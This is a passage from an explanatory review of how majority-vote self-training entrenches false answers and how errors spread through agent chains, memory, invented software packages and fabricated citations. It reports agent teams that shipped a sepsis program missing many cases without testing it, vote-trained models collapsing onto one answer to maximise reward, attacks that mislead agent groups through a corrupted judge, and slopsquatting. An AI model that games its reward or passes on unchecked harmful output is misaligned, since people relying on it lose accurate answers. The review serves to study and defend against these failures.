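2. Treat the most common answer as the correct one.
3. Keep 32 of the samples, and give each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
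4. Update the model to make the rewarded samples more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, so that its new samples decide the next vote.

The size of each push depends on how a sample's reward $r_i$ compares with the average reward for the question, $\bar{r}$, and with the standard deviation of the rewards, $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

If the software trained on all 25 bridge samples, each of the 13 that gave 1928 would get a push of about +0.96. The other 12, including the seven that gave the correct year and the one "I don't know", would each get about −1.04. A unanimous vote produces no push, because every reward equals the average.

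The small open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two mathematics benchmarks, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others.

### How a false majority grows

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that the ideal solution to a version of this training problem multiplies the probability of the modal answer by a constant and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The constant depends on how strongly the training penalizes departures from the original model. If it is $e$ (about 2.72), an answer with probability $p$ that keeps winning the vote moves in each round to

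$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{e\,p}{e\,p+1-p}$$

Suppose a false answer starts at 50% and the true one at 30%.

| Rounds of training | False answer | True answer | Other false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Training doesn't change the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples on this question, because the vote would have returned the false answer from the start. But a single sample is now false 97% of the time instead of 70%. A system that abstains below 80% agreement would usually have declined to answer before training, but would return the false answer after two rounds. A verifier is also less likely to find the true answer, because the chance that it appears among 32 samples falls from nearly 100% to 60% after three rounds and to 12% after five.

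If the true answer had started at 50%, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 95%. In this idealized case, training makes single samples match the original majority answer more often, and the modal ceiling still applies. Real training differs because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update based on one question also changes the answers to others.

### When training on votes fails

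Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for answers that matched its own majority answer, using three sets of mathematics problems. Peak accuracy on separate competition problems was about double the original model's. For two of the training sets, the peak roughly matched the one reached by training with true answers.

On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because samples that all answer "7" agree with one another.

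In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with other rewards based only on a model's own outputs, such as its confidence. All the methods eventually collapsed, but at different times. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when every initial vote was wrong.

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites their finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more, and offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect one problem, while others shift every answer in the same direction, for example toward a favorite number. With $N$ problems, the parameters specific to one problem get only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared ones get all of it. More problems therefore give a shared preference more time to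 grow before each problem settles on its own answer. In Ding's model, collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems. Here $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model is less certain at the start. In a small network that Ding trained without labels, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

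Training on a small set of problems is not always safe, however. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for 240 passes. Nearly all the majority answers were false throughout. The model's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero while its answers became almost unanimous, which made its false answers look almost certain. All four training methods they compared collapsed on this test.

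Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three small models did on each problem during training. Across two benchmarks, the models got worse at 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The models reliably solved another 44.5% from the start.

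The "extinction window" is the early period of training when correct answers still compete with false ones. On the MATH-500 problems where Llama 3.2 3B ended up wrong or got worse, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at first but almost none in the last third of training. Once a false answer dominated the votes, the correct one rarely recovered.

Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for this model, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Solving the other problems every time would have given an accuracy of only 46.2%, so the model must still have solved some of the degraded ones at least part of the time. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the problems.

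### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of a wrong majority vote depends on the other questions in the same update. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems in the same order, once with the true answers and once with the model's own majority answers. The majority answer was right on only about a third of the problems at the start, yet the two runs changed the model in nearly the same way.

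The researchers calculated the update that each kind of reward would produce from the same samples, then compared the updates using a cosine, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for the random choice of problems, the cosine was about 1 for all five models. This comparison left out problems on which the samples were all right or all wrong, where rewards based on true answers provide no training signal. When they included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine was 0.985, although the vote-based update became larger.

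A wrong majority vote has little effect on its own problem because each update combines many problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own samples caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the compared problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

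Errors partly cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions. Suppose every question contributes one unit of useful change in a common direction, and 40% of questions also contribute an error of five units in a random direction. With $B$ questions, the useful changes add up to $B$, but the errors add up to only about $5\sqrt{0.4B}$. The total error is as large as the useful change with 10 questions, but only a tenth as large with 1,000.

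If each of those errors were only one unit but all pointed the same way, they would add up to $0.4B$, or 40% of the size of the useful change, however many questions the batch contained.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards based on true answers. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. When they reversed the same share by a single rule, targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. The errors of majority votes were almost as unrelated to one another as random rewards.

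Training on some questions can therefore improve answers to others, which the idealized update doesn't allow. Wilson and colleagues tested their model on 134 hard problems that were not part of the training. The original model's majority vote was wrong on 66 problems, and 13 of those had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on votes. Only three of the 68 majorities that were originally correct became wrong. Zuo and colleagues' model was also more accurate after training than its original majority vote.

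Training on true answers still worked better. On MATH-500, both methods raised single-sample accuracy by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers.

The runs by Wilson and colleagues were also short, at 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, which used 16 problems per step, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Wilson and colleagues may therefore have stopped before a collapse could begin. Their vote-based run did show one warning sign. The gap between the average reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, so more of the agreement was on false answers.

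### The lucky-hit effect

A false pseudo-label doesn't make every reward wrong. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, describe this as the "lucky hit" effect: other false answers don't match the false winner, so they rightly get no reward. If the winner is false, the share of samples with the right reward is

$$1-w-c$$

where $w$ is the winner's share of the samples and $c$ the correct answer's share. On the bridge question, this is only 20%, because 13 samples get a reward they shouldn't and seven don't get one they should. If 25 samples contain no correct answer and the winner appears just three times, 88% of the rewards are right. On a yes/no question, all of them are wrong.

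The effect helps most when false answers are scattered, but even then the share of correct rewards makes a false label look less harmful than it is. In the example with 88% correct rewards, each of the three samples with the winning answer gets a push of +2.7, while each of the other 22 gets −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare false answer that won by chance.

Shen and colleagues found that in one MATH-500 run, about 94% of rewards were correct both early and late in training. In the last part of training, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for false answers.

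### Mathematics and factual recall

Training a model on its own majority answers works best when those answers are usually right or their errors are specific to each question, when each update covers many different questions, and when training stops early. It is more likely to fail when a weak model faces hard questions, when the same questions recur many times, or when errors push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but their experiments used only mathematics.

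In these studies, the closest test of factual knowledge was GPQA, whose science questions also require reasoning. Zuo and colleagues' training changed GPQA accuracy by −1.4 to +4.9 points for six models, compared with gains of 5.4 to 40.3 points on the mathematics benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TTRL changed GPQA accuracy by −0.8 to +2.6 points for five models. These results suggest little benefit for knowledge, but GPQA doesn't measure recall of isolated facts such as dates and names.

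Training on other questions probably helps factual recall less than it helps math. Learning to solve one equation can help a model solve another, but learning when one bridge opened doesn't help it date the next. If a model doesn't know a date, training could also turn scattered guesses into a consistent error. Under the idealized update, an invented date that starts with a probability of 4% and remains the most common answer would reach 86% after five rounds.

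The experiments by Shafayat and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues excluded outputs without a recognizable answer from the vote. Under the same rule, "I don't know" could never win or earn a reward, so training would discourage it on every question where it appeared alongside rewarded answers. These errors would all push the model toward answering, so they wouldn't cancel out. If the system counted "I don't know" as an answer, training could instead teach the model to abstain on questions where that was its most common response.

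### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they chose those problems by vote share rather than true answers.

Another option is to take all the labels from a fixed earlier model, so that the model's growing preference for an answer can't change the labels it trains on. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this stabilized training and gave about the same accuracy as continually updated votes. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes (33% versus 35%) but provided only 63% of the useful update, compared with 98% for current votes. Fixed labels may therefore also slow training.

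*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, which the software runs. If the program's result matches the solution's, that sample gets extra votes. In the bridge example, if a similar check confirmed all seven samples for 1931 and none for 1928, counting each confirmed sample as two votes would be enough for the correct year to win 14–13. The method improved accuracy most on hard problems. However, a program can repeat a solution's mistaken assumption, and arithmetic can't confirm a historical date.

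TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, tries to preserve correct minority answers. While the most common answer keeps changing, it gives a small reward to other answers that make up at least about a quarter of the samples. It also weakens updates when the vote is unstable, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after competing with others. On Llama 3.2 3B, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But it also rewards false minority answers, and it can't protect a correct answer that rarely appears.

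Other methods also use more than the winning answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority-vote reward discards the information in the other samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) presents a method that treats the winning answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A strict threshold can prevent training on weakly supported guesses, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently will still pass.

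TRUER, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses a few questions with known answers to train a separate model, the rectifier, to recognize when the most common answer is wrong and when a less common one is right. For MATH-500, they set aside 130 such questions. The rectifier checks the most common answer, then the second most common if it rejects the first. If it accepts neither, the question produces no reward.

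TRUER raised accuracy in all nine settings, but some of the gain probably came from using a larger model as the rectifier. For Qwen3-1.7B on the AMC problems, a 4-billion-parameter rectifier added 3.3 points, while one the same size as the trained model added 1.0.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead obtain true answers during training. Their method, CARE, estimates which pseudo-labels are unreliable, requests true answers where a correction would change the update most, and drops the remaining doubtful questions. With true answers for 20% of the samples, CARE consistently outperformed TTRL in mathematics and logic. In a separate test, using the true answers to find and remove every false pseudo-label was enough to stabilize training.

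The table compares three remedies with plain vote-based training. The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the gains don't rank the methods.

| Remedy | Model and test | Plain votes | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-verified votes | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Tool-verified votes | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| TTRL-Guard | Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 42.3% | 45.5% |
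| TTRL-Guard | Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| TRUER, larger rectifier | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 56.1% | 59.4% |

### Filtering synthetic data by agreement

Developers can also use votes to build a training set before training begins. A model writes many solutions to each question, and the software keeps those that reach the majority answer, sometimes only when agreement is high. The developer then trains a model to imitate these solutions. Shafayat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this improved performance on mathematics, usually with one or a few rounds of training. With a single round, the labels can't drift as the model changes, but any false ones stay in the data.

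Such a filter, like abstaining when agreement is low, removes scattered errors but keeps false answers that most samples share. In the 60/40 example, 30% of the labels would still be false if the filter required 20 of 25 samples to agree.

Imitating filtered solutions also loses the benefit of the lucky-hit effect, in which reinforcement learning leads the model away from other false answers even when the majority answer is false. A filtered data set contains only solutions that reached the majority answer, so when that answer is false, every example for that question trains the model to repeat it. Developers can reduce this risk by checking the answers against outside evidence before training, including those on which every sample agreed.

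## How a false answer spreads through agents, software and documents

Besides supplying a voted answer as training data, a system can pass it to another agent, save it in memory, write it into a program or publish it in a document. In the bridge example, the system would usually pass on only the sentence "The bridge opened in 1928." The recipient doesn't learn that only 13 of 25 samples gave that year, that seven gave the correct year, 1931, or that all 25 came from one model, so it can easily mistake repetitions of one answer for agreement between independent sources.

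### Counting copies as witnesses

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that judges such claims is right 80% of the time. If the source supports the claim, the odds that it is true rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. If five independent sources all support it, each of them multiplies the odds by four:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^5 = 1024$$

Odds of 1,024 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.9%. But if four of the five sources copied the fifth, they would have agreed with it whether or not it was right. The copies add no evidence, so the probability stays at 80%. A reader who mistakes them for independent sources underestimates the risk of error by a factor of about 200.

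Even a small chance of copying matters. If there is a 10% chance that all five sources go back to one and a 90% chance that they are independent, the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{0.1(0.8)+0.9(0.8)^5}{0.1+0.9(0.8^5+0.2^5)} \approx 0.95$$

The risk of error rises from 0.1% to about 5%. Five independent sources almost never support the same falsehood, so when five sources do, copying is nearly always the reason.

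Readers can make the same mistake with votes from a single model. In the 60/40 example, the model is right 62% of the time on average. If an answer wins by 20 votes to 5, a reader who treats the 25 samples as independent witnesses, each right 62% of the time, would put the odds that it is correct at $(0.62/0.38)^{15}$, or about 1,500 to 1. Such an answer is right only 33% of the time. More samples show more precisely which answer the model favors, but they don't add another source for the bridge's opening date.

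### Later text that builds on an earlier error

An error can spread within a single response, because a false statement early on influences everything after it. Muru Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024). They found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often began with a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims, many of which the models could identify as false when asked about them separately. In the AAAI fellowship example described earlier, gpt-oss-20b similarly guessed a date and then invented support for it in its reasoning.

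Separate samples offer some protection, because an error in one can't influence the others. This protection ends when software puts the winning answer into a new prompt. If the prompt gives 1928 as the bridge's opening date and asks for a history of the town, the model may add details that fit 1928. The snowballing experiments didn't use votes, so it is an inference that a voted answer has this effect. A sensible precaution is to check each important claim in a new conversation, without the text that depends on it.

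### From one agent to the next

Errors can shrink as well as grow when agents pass text to one another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. Software split each version into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, using a list of reference facts and a language model as a judge, with higher scores for claims that had less factual support.

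The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected or weakened an unsupported claim in 54.6% of cases, kept the error in 21.3%, and made it worse in 7.3%. Agents deleted another 11.4% of claims, and distorted or needlessly removed true ones in 3.8% of cases.

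Deleting a doubtful claim improves the score without making the text more informative. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains.

The models' positions in the chain may also explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for all first agents, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for all third agents, both to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and Llama last, so the score could have fallen simply because Llama's text scores lower. A separate comparison of agent orders suggests that revision did help. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it went first. This improvement of about 0.09 is smaller than the 0.15 in the main result.

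These chains began with a single response rather than a vote. An answer chosen by vote may be harder to correct, because the errors that remain after voting tend to be ones the model makes consistently, and a second agent running on the same model will probably make them too.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested groups of agents instead of chains. Six agents answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and a trivia set over five rounds, reading other agents' latest answers in each round before responding again. The amplification factor in the table is below 1 if false claims became less common during the discussion and above 1 if they became more common. The attacks were deliberate attempts to mislead the group.

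| Condition | Accuracy | False claims | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.6% | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Coordinated attack | 90.3% | 9.7% | 1.12 |
| Seeded attack | 78.1% | 12.8% | 1.28 |
| Corrupted judge | 75.0% | 16.4% | 1.45 |

Discussion slightly reduced errors without an attack, but increased them in all three attacks. The corrupted judge did the most damage. It was also the only attack in which agents adopted false claims more often in the second round than in the first (18.1%, up from 16.7%). Systems that let one judge choose among samples may have a similar weak point, since every later step relies on the judge's choice.

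False claims also spread further when agents read more of one another's answers. Under attack, 9.1% of claims were false when the agents formed a ring, 12.6% when every agent could read all the others, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents linked the rest. An agent that reads five answers may see the same false claim five times, with no sign that it started with one agent.

A group of agents can have an amplification factor above 1 and still make a smaller share of false claims than a single agent. In Jamshidi's main comparison, groups without any defense had an amplification factor of 1.34, but 11.8% of their claims were false, compared with 13.1% for a single agent. The groups used six times as many tokens.

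Checking claims against outside evidence was the best single defense, lowering the share of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving less weight to unreliable agents lowered it to 9.7%, and temporarily excluding them lowered it to 10.4%. Using all three together lowered it to 7.2%.

### Teams in which nobody checks

An agent is unlikely to correct an error if it assumes another agent has already checked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance the two goals.

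The teams' programs missed more cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

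On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility: each agent does its own part and none looks after the whole. This explained the results of the news task less well.

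Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasized safety. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file.

This experiment measured how teams weighed safety against cost, not how often they passed on false statements, so applying it to voted answers is an inference. But the same gap can easily arise when one agent samples and votes, another writes a report from the result, and a third edits it. The writer may assume the vote was a check, and the editor may assume the writer checked the date. Giving one agent or person the job of verifying facts, and the authority to stop publication, would make clear who has to look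 up the bridge.

### Memory and search collections

Many agents keep notes and read them later. If an agent stores "The bridge opened in 1928" after a vote, that sentence may be in the prompt the next time the question comes up. Suppose the note raises the share of samples that give 1928 from 52% to 90%. In a second vote, 22 or 23 of 25 samples would then give 1928 instead of 13, and the agent could store this apparently stronger result too. Agreement would have grown without anyone consulting evidence about the bridge. The 90% is invented, and the real effect would depend on the model and the wording of the note.

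A search tool can create the same loop on a larger scale. Searching for evidence is a useful check on an answer only if the documents it finds weren't based on that answer. If the publishers of five websites ask the same system about the bridge and post its answer, a later search will find five pages that support 1928. A model that treats these pages as independent sources will be far too confident in the date.

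Academic search engines can make copies of a false citation look like evidence. According to the website Information Matters, Google Scholar collects the citations inside papers as well as the papers themselves. A non-existent article can therefore appear in search results after other papers have cited it, and a researcher who looks it up may take the listing as proof that the article exists.

Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarizes how Williamson found a reference, possibly invented by AI, to an article he had never written. He traced it through a growing number of papers that treat it as a genuine source. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes another non-existent paper, with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay also points out that such references existed before language models. People can spread an invented reference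 by copying it from one another, so a large number of citations doesn't mean that a model produced the reference repeatedly.

An agent can reduce the risk by storing the vote count with each note and marking the note as unchecked. When it later looks for evidence, it should leave out its own notes and any documents it wrote from them.

### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the name of one of these packages and uploads malicious code under it. Anyone who then follows the model's advice will install that code.

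Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and they often invent the same package again when given the same prompt. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen et al. (2025) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million packages recommended didn't exist. They then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

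A vote over those ten answers would remove the many invented names that never returned, but it would unanimously confirm the many that returned every time. The 43% applies only to prompts that had already produced an invented name, and the repeated tests focused on a few models from 2024 or earlier.

Names that recur are also more useful to attackers. If 1,000 programmers ask a model similar questions and all get the same invented package name, an attacker can reach all of them by registering that one name, rather than having to guess and register 1,000 different ones. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can monitor the output of popular models on a large scale and collect the invented names that appear often. They can find the most frequent ones by sampling a model repeatedly.

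In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado. Models repeatedly told users to install "huggingface-cli", a package that didn't exist. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. The download count doesn't show how many of those downloads came from people following a model's advice.

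Newer models invent fewer packages than many older ones, but different models invent some of the same ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prompts from the earlier study in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Of the 2,282 different names the models invented, 104 came from all five. A vote among these models could therefore return a package that doesn't exist. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study doesn't show how often one model repeats a name.

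More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single edit, such as one changed letter. Churilov suggests that models may have learned some of the shared names from the same tutorials and documentation, which can refer to a package informally or by the name of one of its parts.

Attacks using these names seem to be uncommon so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and security teams also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so the other registrations may have been harmless. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. The study found no increase in registrations, but it could have detected only a large one. The models also recommended at least 23 names that attackers had used to distribute malware before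 the registries removed it.

Changing how a model chooses its words only slightly reduces the number of package names it invents. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended by default didn't exist. Always taking the most probable token lowered this to 19.3%, so random sampling probably caused only a minority of the errors. Retrieval, which gives the model outside information, lowered it to 11.5%.

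Retrieval doesn't help equally in every programming language. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that neither retrieval nor asking a model to revise its own answer effectively reduced invented packages in Rust. However, an invented name in Rust code is less immediately dangerous, because the code alone doesn't trigger a download. The programmer also has to list the package in a separate project file.

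Looking up each name in the registry is a more direct remedy, but software has to look up the package's registry name, which can differ from the name used in code. Python code imports the package "opencv-python", for example, as "cv2". Earlier versions of Churilov's study contained this kind of mistake and counted some correct code as false. Correcting it was the main reason the study's error rates later fell by about a fifth.

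A lookup also can't stop an attack that has already begun, because the malicious package then exists, so software must check other signs of whether a package is trustworthy. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) trained a classifier on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. When their system detects a suspicious name, it prompts the model again at a higher temperature and eventually switches to a stronger model. In tests on 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages. The tested models invented packages in 0–10% of routine tasks, but in 40–73% of tasks designed to provoke the error.

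### Invented references

Invented references are easier to count than most false statements, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real works don't turn up because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the share of missing titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

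Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv, a large archive of papers not yet peer reviewed, got past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 biology papers from a similar archive with their later journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

An audit in the medical journal *The Lancet* also found a steep rise in fabricated references. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it identified 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

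The two studies' figures for the scale of the problem differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references appeared in one biomedical collection in August 2025 alone, twice the audit's total for more than three years. Their figure is an estimate of the excess of missing titles, while the audit's total includes only identified fabrications and could leave out many others.

Invented references also appear in papers at computer science conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references at one computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented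 references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of invented content outside science, in court filings and government policy documents.

In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two invented references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). This is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one. The small number also makes the false references harder to spot among the real ones.

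Invented references seem to recur less consistently than invented packages. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that half of the results were invalid, with rates from 14% to 95% depending on the model. Real references were more stable across repeated requests. The highest average stability score for any model was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones. Famous papers recurred most often.

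Asking several times and keeping only the references that recur could therefore remove many false ones, though it would also discard real but less famous papers. Results for packages and references may differ because a package name is short, while a reference has a title, authors and a year, all of which can vary. The tests also differed, since the repeated package test used only prompts that had already produced an invented name.

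Checks that rely on citations in other papers can miss false references that recur. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers cited it. This rule avoids rejecting real works missing from the databases, but it would also accept a non-existent article whose citation many authors had copied, such as the one attributed to Williamson. The method may therefore undercount the false references that have spread the furthest.

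Asking a model whether a reference exists is not a reliable check either. In *GhostCite*, the 13 models had access to online search and judged 100 references, half of them valid. They were right 38% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A better method is to find each work in a database and open it. Tay describes academic search tools that copy the details of a reference from a fixed database, so the model never writes them. This nearly eliminates invented references, but the model can still misrepresent what a real paper found. Someone has to read the relevant passage to catch such errors.

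Published errors also need correcting so that other authors don't copy them. In one paper from the *Lancet* audit, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Topaz, who co-wrote the audit, told Retraction Watch that journals should retract papers whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. Topaz considers a correction more proportionate for papers with one or two fabricated references that don't affect the main findings.

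### Recording where an answer came from

A system could attach the vote counts and the name of the model to the answer, in a short record that stays with the claim when an agent, a program or a document uses it. For the bridge, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge opened in 1928 |
| Support | 13 of 25 samples |
| Other answers | 1931 (7), 1929 (3), 1934 (1), "I don't know" (1) |
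| Origin | One model and one prompt, with a number that identifies the vote |
| Outside evidence | None |
| Responsible for checking | A named person or agent |

An agent that reads this record could search for both 1928 and 1931 before writing anything. A memory system could record the question as open instead of storing 1928 as a fact.

The number that identifies the vote would also help software count sources instead of copies. If five documents contain the same claim with the same number, the claim came from one vote, so the documents should count as one source.

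Two claims with different numbers may still come from the same model or rely on the same web page, so they are not necessarily independent. The record should therefore also list any pages the model used.

A person who retypes the sentence about the bridge will probably not copy its record, and most existing text has no record at all. Software should treat a claim without a record as having an unknown origin, not as an independent source. None of the experiments above tested such records, so their benefits are inferred from how these errors spread.

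A record doesn't correct a false answer by itself. Somebody still has to check the town's archives and discover that the bridge opened in 1931. They could then use the vote's identifying number to find and correct the notes, programs and documents that still contain 1928.
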